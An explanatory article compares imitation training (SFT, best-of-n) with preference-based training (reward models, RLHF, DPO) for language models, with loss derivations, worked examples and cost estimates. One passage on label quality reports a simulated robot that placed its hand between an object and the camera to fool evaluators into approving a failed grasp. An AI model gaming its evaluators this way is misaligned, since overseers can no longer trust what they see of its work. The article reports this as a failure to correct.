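# Imitating one good trajectory or learning from many pairwise preferences: training a policy with limited data

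## What are imitation training and preference-based training?

Imitation training and preference-based training both use examples to change a machine-learning system's behaviour. In imitation training, the examples are good runs of a task, and the system learns to act as the demonstrator did. In preference-based training, the examples are pairs of runs with a label marking the better one, and the system learns to favour runs like those labelled better. Developers of language models usually use both, starting with imitation. But money or hours spent producing one kind of example are not available for the other, so Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, treat the two as competing for a single annotation budget.

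### The basic terms

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete run of a policy, and a reward is a number that measures how good that run was.

When a learner driver practises parallel parking, the policy is the learner's set of habits, or what the learner is likely to do with the wheel and pedals given where the car and the kerb are. Each attempt is a trajectory, from pulling up alongside the gap to switching off the engine. The instructor could mark it out of ten, and the mark would be a reward. If the instructor parks the car while the learner watches, that attempt is a demonstration, a trajectory for the learner to copy. If the instructor instead watches two of the learner's attempts and says the second was better, the remark and the two attempts make a comparison.

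A language model is a policy too. Its actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its situation is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. A full answer is a trajectory. If a tenant asks for a letter demanding the return of a deposit, a letter written by a solicitor can serve as a demonstration. Two drafts from the model, with a note that the first is firmer and clearer, form a comparison, also called a preference pair.

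A demonstration should be good enough to copy, but the preferred answer in a comparison only has to be better than the other one. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can learn from a comparison even if every answer in it is wrong. For example, if two parking attempts both end a metre from the kerb, a label that correctly marks the second as better is still useful, even though nobody should copy that attempt.

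### The two routes

Imitation training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action at each step of a demonstration. For a language model, this means making each token of the demonstrated answer more likely, given the tokens before it. Language model researchers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and robotics researchers call it behaviour cloning. The learner does not need to act during training. Reward matters only beforehand, when someone decides which trajectory is worth copying.

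The older form of preference-based training has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a trajectory and predicts its reward, so that its predictions agree with the labels on the comparisons. They then apply reinforcement learning: the policy produces new trajectories, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving far from where it started, because the reward model is reliable only on trajectories similar to those it was trained on. With this method, a few thousand human judgements can yield scores for any number of new trajectories. However, it is complex, because developers must train several networks and the policy must keep generating text as it learns.

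*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The method, known as DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training.

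The usual reason for collecting comparisons even when good demonstrations exist is that judging is easier than doing. Lambert makes this one of the core intuitions for the whole approach, and it holds for AI judges as well as human ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds three limitations of demonstrations as a guide to what people want: good ones are not always available, a system that learns from them struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would like a machine to do. For example, a driver who habitually brakes late may well prefer a car that brakes early. These are reasons to collect comparisons as well as demonstrations, but they do not establish how many comparisons it takes to replace one good demonstration.

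### From a driving network to InstructGPT

The best-known early example of behaviour cloning is a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera and range-finder images. Dean Pomerleau described it in *ALVINN* in 1988. This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction of travel, rather than from a human driver. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

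Pomerleau's 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced a human driver. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network learned to reproduce the person's steering from the current camera image. After five minutes of this training, the network could drive on stretches of road that were not in its training data, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

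This early success at imitation depended on examples that the driver never gave. Pomerleau saw two problems with plain copying. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of how to return there after drifting. A long straight stretch would also supply so many similar images that the network would lose its ability to take curves. To fix the first problem, Pomerleau shifted every camera image sideways in software, which gave 14 extra views of the van out of position, each with a corrected steering direction. To fix the second, the system kept a pool of 200 varied scenes to train on, so that the latest stretch of road could not crowd out the rest.

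Learning from preferences is newer than imitation learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, extended it to modern neural networks. It addressed tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to judge. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy to maximise the reward it predicted, and they showed the person new clips as the policy improved.

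Their showpiece was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a trick that a person can't demonstrate for it. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, adds that the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours in the background. It also reports that a reward function that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant flip. The method saved human effort, but the policy still needed a great deal of practice.

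InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its language model GPT-3, combined imitation and preference-based training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for 12,725 prompts. Next, for 33,207 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there must have been between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning against the reward model on another 31,144 prompts, which needed no human labels.

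Contractors preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-3's, and they preferred the answers after reinforcement learning to both. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in both ways to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result made the combination famous, but we cannot tell from it which kind of data is more useful, because the comparisons were used in addition to the demonstrations and there were far more of them.

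### Where a high-reward trajectory comes from

The good trajectory to copy may come from a human expert, as it did for Pomerleau's van and the first step of InstructGPT, or from a stronger model. For example, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples from the pipeline behind its larger reasoning model.

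The trajectory may also come from the learner. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n trajectories for the same task, and a reward model or another scorer picks the best one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and used the one its reward model scored highest for fine-tuning. Practitioners, including Lambert, often call this rejection sampling and reserve "best-of-n" for picking the best answer to a user's request without any training. This kind of imitation can depend indirectly on preference data, since the scorer is often a reward model trained on comparisons. Lambert also suggests training a second copy on randomly chosen samples as a control, to check whether selecting by score improves the results.

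Text used to train several models may have been generated by only one of them. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled only from its largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, and used the best samples to fine-tune both that model and the smaller ones. The smaller models were therefore learning from a stronger model, while the largest was learning from its own outputs.

This affects what the learner gains and loses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers, which came either from a 70-billion-parameter model or from the model being trained. On instruction following, the stronger model's answers could improve performance on the target task more, but they also did more damage to other abilities. Using a model's own answers did not fully prevent this damage if the researchers collected them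 only once, before training. Collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data reduced the damage substantially. Trajectories sampled from the policy being trained are called on-policy data, and strictly, a policy's own answers stop being on-policy as soon as the policy starts to change.

*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result, though only in one setting, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning finance. Training on ground-truth answers raised the finance score by 28.1 points and lowered a general score by 8.7. Training on trajectories from a teacher model raised the finance score by 24.5 points and lowered the general score by 5.7. When the student wrote the opening of each answer and the teacher responded to it, the finance score rose by 25.3 points and the general score fell by 2.6. Results from a study of imitating experts therefore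 may not apply to a policy that imitates its own outputs.

### Why the data may be limited

Expert time is the obvious shortage. Lambert reports that buyers of labels for mathematical reasoning or coding have to book the work weeks ahead, and that preference data becomes outdated if they aren't ready to use it when it arrives.

Other shortages are harder to fix with money. Some situations are rare, and skilled demonstrators encounter them even less often. The driver who never drifts, for example, provides no examples of drifting. Coverage is the extent to which the training data includes the situations and actions that matter to the final policy. A large dataset can have poor coverage, as when it records an hour of driving on a straight road.

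People also differ in taste. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, yet any two of them agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. Labels from a crowd are therefore an imperfect guide to what one particular user likes. If the aim is to suit that user, only the user's own labels are fully relevant, and few people will make thousands of comparisons.

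Although judging a task is usually easier than doing it, some tasks are also hard to judge, and labels are less useful when the evaluator can't see what happened. Christiano and colleagues failed to get past the first level of the game Qbert with human labels, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled evaluators into approving. More labels of that quality would have made the problem worse, so OpenAI added visual cues for depth.

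### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose a language model produces eight answers to one prompt, each 1,000 tokens long. A person, a reward model, or an automatic test (if the task is to write a program, for example) scores the answers, and no two scores are equal.

The developer can fine-tune the model on the best answer and discard the other seven. This is best-of-n with n equal to eight, and the model trains on 1,000 tokens, all from an answer it could already produce. Alternatively, the developer can use the scores to compare the answers in pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and the model may train on all of them or on a selection, such as the best answer against the worst. Seven of the pairs include the best answer, and the other 21 compare only answers that best-of-n discards.

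The 28 pairs provide less information than 28 independent comparisons would because they overlap heavily. Every answer appears in seven of them, and all 28 follow from a single ranking of the eight answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset as if they were separate, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. Turning scores into comparisons also discards the margins, so a narrow win and a large one produce the same label.

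## What does one training step change under each method?

At each training step, the software computes a number called the loss, then computes the gradient, which lists how a small change to each of the network's parameters would alter the loss. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Imitation and preference-based training can start from the same network and the same eight answers to a prompt, but they use different losses, so they differ in which probabilities a step raises and which it lowers.

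### The loss for imitation

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, gives each token $y_t$ a probability that depends on the prompt and on the earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which is a sum over tokens:

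$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token that already has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient is a sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Stepping against this gradient makes every token of the demonstration more likely in its place.

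Because probabilities sum to one, making the demonstrated token more likely makes other tokens less likely. The network first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for each score, which is the token's probability minus one for the demonstrated token and the token's probability for every other token. Suppose the model is drafting the tenant's letter and gives "request" a probability of 0.7, "demand" 0.2 and "want" 0.1, while the solicitor wrote "demand". The step raises the score of "demand" by 0.8 and lowers "request" by 0.7 and "want" by 0.1, each multiplied by the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the step also changes its predictions for other sentences and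 prompts.

The SFT loss is a sum of non-negative terms and is zero only if every demonstrated token has probability 1. With one demonstration, the loss is lowest for a policy that always produces that answer word for word, so training ends in memorisation unless the developer stops early. If several demonstrations for the same prompt differ, the policy with the lowest loss reproduces their proportions. For example, if half the solicitors write "demand" and half write "request", that policy gives each word probability 0.5.

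### Copying the best of eight answers

Reinforcement learning starts from another quantity, the average reward of the policy's own answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The parameters don't affect the reward of any particular answer, only the chance of producing it. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient of the average reward is

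$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Researchers call this a policy gradient. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, estimates it from samples: draw some answers, take the SFT direction for each, multiply by the reward, and average. Most reinforcement learning on language models therefore looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs, as Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

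Now give the best of the eight answers a reward of 1 and the other seven a reward of 0. Seven terms vanish, and the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} r_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{8}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

An SFT step on the best answer moves the parameters in the same direction but eight times as far, and adjusting the learning rate can cancel the difference. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report, gives the same derivation for answers that a checker marks right or wrong, in which case several of the eight may score 1.

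When answers are marked right or wrong, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of by eight changes how much weight each prompt gets. Davis and Recht show that plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of the probability of a correct answer, while averaging over only the correct samples follows the gradient of something close to its logarithm. The logarithm is steeper near zero, so relative to REINFORCE, a prompt the model solves 5% of the time gets ten times the weight of one it solves half the time. They see no general reason to prefer either method, since a sufficiently flexible policy would reach the same optimum with both.

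Copying the winner is exactly equivalent to reinforcement learning only while the eight answers come from the current policy. After a few steps the policy has changed, and a policy-gradient method would sample eight new answers and perhaps reward a different one. A developer who keeps training on the stored winner is doing ordinary SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how training without negative examples keeps the policy close to the data, which limits progress until the developer samples again.

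How far the policy should move also depends on the number of winners. *BOND* (2024) gives an exact formula for the distribution of best-of-n answers. If ties are rare, an answer that beats a fraction $p$ of the policy's other answers becomes about $n\,p^{\,n-1}$ times as likely as before. When n is eight, an answer better than 90% of the rest becomes 3.8 times as likely, a median answer falls to a sixteenth of its original probability, and no answer becomes more than eight times as likely. Training on a great many winners for one prompt would move the policy towards this moderately sharper distribution, whereas training on a single winner moves it towards that one answer.

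The seven losers contribute nothing to the step above. Reinforcement learning methods commonly make use of them by subtracting the group's average reward, here 1/8, before updating. The winner then has a weight of 7/8 and each loser −1/8. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) includes a baseline of this type that gives credit only to the best of k samples. Averaged over many draws from the policy, the subtraction leaves the direction of the update unchanged and only reduces the noise. In a single step on eight answers, however, it pushes down the probabilities of the seven losers, which SFT on the winner ignores.

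### Copying an answer from outside

A solicitor's letter is not a sample from the policy, so the argument about the best of eight doesn't apply to it directly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, found a way to write SFT on outside data as a policy gradient anyway. If $y^*$ is the demonstration, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

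The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ equals 1 when the policy reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a reward. Dividing by the probability the policy gives the demonstration multiplies that reward by 2 if the probability is 0.5, and by 1,000 if it is 0.001. Wu and colleagues argue that such large weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit to rare examples. They argue that this helps explain why SFT often generalises worse than reinforcement learning.

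Their correction takes one line of code. They multiply the loss for each token by that token's current probability, and treat the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)\right] \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

Here sg ("stop-gradient") means that the multiplier is treated as a constant. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the multiplier cancels the division. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) therefore follows the gradient of each demonstrated token's probability, while SFT follows the gradient of its log probability.

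DFT improved accuracy on mathematics much more than SFT did. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, and DFT raised it to 27.1%. Li and colleagues reproduced the gap with the same model over three training runs, with averages of 15.4% for SFT and 32.3% for DFT.

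The explanation is less secure than the result. Li and colleagues note that the factor of 1/π doesn't make the actual update explode, because the policy reproduces an unlikely demonstration correspondingly rarely. A weight of 1,000 on an event with probability 0.001 averages out to 1. The push on the demonstrated token's score under SFT is one minus its probability, and can never exceed 1. DFT multiplies that push by the probability:

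| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push on its score under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

So DFT mostly ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This can help if those tokens are mistakes or quirks of phrasing, but it can hurt if they are what the demonstration has to teach. Wu and colleagues found such a case in Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. In controlled synthetic tests, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT can beat SFT when there is too little data for its difficulty, but has limited capacity to fit very complex data.

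DFT also sharpens the policy. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that reaches the optimum for one set of weights, recomputes the weights and repeats. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by the frequencies in the data. Suppose "demand" appears in 60% of the letters and "request" in 40%, and the model starts with the two equally likely. SFT settles at 60 to 40. Under DFT the ratio is 1.5 to 1 after one round and about 58 to 1 after ten, and the probability of "request" approaches zero as the rounds continue. Computing the weights once, from a frozen copy of the starting model, gives a fixed target and stops the sharpening from compounding.

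Sharpening may account for part of DFT's success in mathematics. Wu and colleagues tested their models by sampling answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that puts less probability on bad steps will score better even if it has learned no new mathematics. They also trained a model on its own answers. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Plain SFT on these reached 24.0% and DFT 35.4%. DPO, trained on 100,000 pairs from the same sampled answers, reached 23.2%. DFT's advantage over SFT was therefore almost as large as it was with outside demonstrations. Copying correct answers with plain SFT also scored about the same as learning from pairs, though this was one experiment with one small model.

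### From comparisons to a loss

To train on comparisons, a developer needs some assumption that connects a label to the rewards of the two answers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden reward, and makes the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

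Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. People can therefore disagree or make mistakes, and do so most often when the rewards are close. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons cannot show whether the answers to that prompt are all good or all poor.

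Developers train a reward model to predict $r$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. DPO reaches a loss for the policy itself by a short derivation, which begins with the goal that developers set for reinforcement learning with a reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

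The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

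$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through this distribution:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\right]$$

Substituting that expression for $r$ into the goal gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1, the best policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-reward answer when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1.

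The solution is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share a prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and choose the parameters that make the observed labels most likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\right]\right), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

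Here $s_\theta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of an answer $y$ since training began. The software averages the loss over all the pairs. Lambert stresses in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the method still has a reward model, $\beta s_\theta(y)$, which training fits to the comparisons.

### What a DPO step does

Call the expression inside $\sigma$ the scaled margin, $m$. It measures how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since training began. The gradient is

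$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is an SFT step on the preferred answer, and the second is a reversed SFT step on the rejected one. If both answers open with the same words, their contributions cancel, so the update starts where the answers diverge. From there, every token of the preferred answer gets the same weight, including any mistakes, and the label doesn't identify which sentence made the answer better.

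The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales each pair's contribution to the update. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the policy has moved the wrong way, to a margin of −2, the factor rises to 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose margins are still low or negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make a language model degenerate. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, regardless of which answer is more probable under the model.

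Because $\beta$ is often small, a margin of 2 requires a large change in the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, those odds must grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this takes only a 1% rise in the probability of each token in the preferred answer and a 1% fall for each token in the rejected one.

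DPO has its own version of the single-demonstration problem. With only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows more generally, without assuming Bradley–Terry, that the policy that minimises the loss adjusts the reference model according to how often an answer appears as preferred relative to how often it appears as rejected. In a small dataset, most answers appear only once, as either preferred or rejected, so this ratio is infinite or zero. The shrinking gradient weight then slows the policy's changes, but there is no minimum at which they would stop.

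### What fresh samples add

With a separate reward model, the training step again applies the policy gradient to the policy's new answers. The reward for each answer is the reward model's score minus the penalty, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The step makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, even if no person has ever seen anything like them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from the model's own generations as the main difference between reinforcement learning and SFT.

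On-policy answers show what the policy does now. If it starts opening every letter with a threat of legal action, the next batch will include such letters and the reward model can give them low scores. Training on a fixed set of pairs can't correct the habit unless some pair includes it. Lambert considers this a likely reason DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and describes online variants of DPO that generate and label new pairs during training. However, the new scores are predictions from the same comparisons, so they add no human judgements.

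Davis and Recht stress that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a correct answer. Imitation doesn't have this limit. An SFT step pushes hardest on the tokens in the demonstration that the policy would almost never have chosen, so the policy can learn a legal phrase from a solicitor's letter even if sampling would never have produced it.

### What each loss leaves open

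The SFT loss has no term for bad answers. A step lowers each alternative to the demonstrated token in proportion to its current probability, regardless of its quality. In the tenant's letter, "request" fell seven times as much as "want", although a solicitor might consider "request" nearly as good as "demand". Reweighting the tokens, as DFT does, doesn't help. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) observes that such methods strengthen or weaken the imitation without specifying how to distribute the remaining probability.

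A reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest does not distinguish between valid answers. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that always gives the same valid answer gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all of them. Adding the KL penalty removes this tie, because the best policy then keeps the valid answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

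DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that it doesn't constrain the absolute probability of either answer or where the remaining probability goes. For example, if both answers start with a probability of 0.10, one policy might move the preferred and rejected answers to 0.20 and 0.05, and another might move them to 0.04 and 0.01. The loss is identical because both policies make the preferred answer four times as likely as the rejected one. But the second policy makes the preferred answer less likely than it was before training, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) and Lambert both say can happen in practice. It also moves 0.15 of the probability to answers that nobody compared, and the data has no labels showing whether those answers are good.

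## What do the two methods cost in computation and labelling?

When people label short answers, the labels cost over a thousand times as much as the computer time for training on them. Training on a comparison takes more computation than training on a demonstration, but the difference is negligible next to the price of the labels. It matters more when an AI model supplies the labels for a fraction of a cent, or when the policy is very large. Producing a good long trajectory, such as a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug, can cost far more than training on it.

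### Operations in a training step

A standard rule for estimating computation uses the number of parameters in the network, $N$, and the number of tokens in the trajectory, $T$. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, which computes the probabilities, takes about $2NT$ operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many, for a total of about $6NT$. The rule omits most of the work of relating each token to the earlier ones (attention). This omitted work grows with the square of the trajectory's length, so it adds little at 1,000 tokens but can double the total at around 100,000.

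One SFT pass over a demonstration therefore takes $6NT$ operations, or 48 trillion for a model with 8 billion parameters and an answer of 1,000 tokens. A DPO comparison has two answers, so running the policy forward and backward on both takes $12NT$. The reference model runs only forward on each answer, which adds $4NT$. The total is $16NT$, or 2.7 times the computation for a demonstration with one answer of the same length.

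Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured a similar ratio in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, where DPO took two to three times as much GPU time as SFT. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. This skips about a third of the work in a training pass, so the counts fall to roughly $4NT$ for SFT and $12NT$ for DPO, a ratio of 3.

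The reference model never changes, so a developer can save its probabilities from the first pass over the data and reuse them in later passes. Those later passes of full DPO then take $12NT$ floating-point operations per comparison.

### The eight answers again

In the earlier example, a model wrote eight answers to one prompt. Training it to imitate the best one takes $6NT$ floating-point operations. Training on all 28 pairs separately takes $28 \times 16NT = 448NT$, about 75 times as many.

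Most of that work is repetition, because every answer goes through both networks seven times. An answer enters the DPO loss only through its change in log-probability, $s_\theta(y)$. The software can compute this change once for each of the eight answers and take all 28 differences from the results. Eight training passes require $48NT$ and eight reference passes require $16NT$, for a total of $64NT$.

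| What the model trains on | Operations | Relative to copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer (SFT) | $6NT$ | 1 |
| Best against worst (DPO) | $16NT$ | 2.7 |
| All 28 pairs, shared passes (DPO) | $64NT$ | 11 |
| All 28 pairs, separately (DPO) | $448NT$ | 75 |

The shared version makes one update from all 28 pairs, whereas the separate version can make 28 updates, one after another. In the first shared update every pair has a weight of 0.5, so an answer gains 0.5 for each win and loses 0.5 for each defeat. The best answer gets a weight of 3.5, the second 2.5, and so on down to −3.5 for the worst. Each of these weights is multiplied by $\beta$.

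Grouping pairs by prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, allows the same saving when training a reward model. With 64 prompts in each batch, a full batch could hold 2,304 comparisons but only 576 answers. Lambert describes this grouping as common practice, with the loss averaged within each prompt so that prompts with more answers don't dominate.

These counts exclude generating the answers. Generating eight adds $16NT$ operations whichever method follows, which brings the total to $22NT$ for copying the best answer and $80NT$ for the shared comparisons. The ratio drops from 11 to less than 4. Generation is also slower than training for the same number of operations, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once in training but must generate them one at a time.

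### Memory and reinforcement learning

In a common setup, full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. These hold the parameter, its gradient, and the running averages and high-precision copy that the optimiser uses to update it. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, plus room for intermediate results. DPO adds a frozen reference model at 2 bytes per parameter, which takes another 16 gigabytes, and it needs room for the intermediate results of two answers. Saving the reference model's probabilities beforehand avoids keeping that model in memory. LoRA can avoid it too, because switching off the added matrices restores the starting model.

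Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs more memory. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adds a value network, trained alongside the policy to predict the reward. If the policy, value network, reward model and reference model all have 8 billion parameters, the policy and value network take 128 gigabytes each because they are being trained, and the frozen reward and reference models take 16 each, for a total of 288. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the total by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters for every size of policy, including the one with 175 billion. Larger reward models might have predicted labels better, but their training was less stable and they would have greatly increased the computation PPO needed.

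Each new trajectory in reinforcement learning takes $2NT$ of computation to generate, $2NT$ for the reference model, $2NT$ for a reward model of the same size and $6NT$ for the policy update. The total is $12NT$, or $18NT$ with a value network. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a reward model reads the finished answer in a single pass, which is considerably less demanding than generating it.

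The larger demand on computation comes from the number of new trajectories. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter web-search agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took about 240 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, during which the agent produced 12,800 trajectories, took about 1,536 GPU-hours, or about seven minutes of GPU time per trajectory. The rewards were numerical scores rather than comparisons, but learning from a reward model would require the same kind of sampling.

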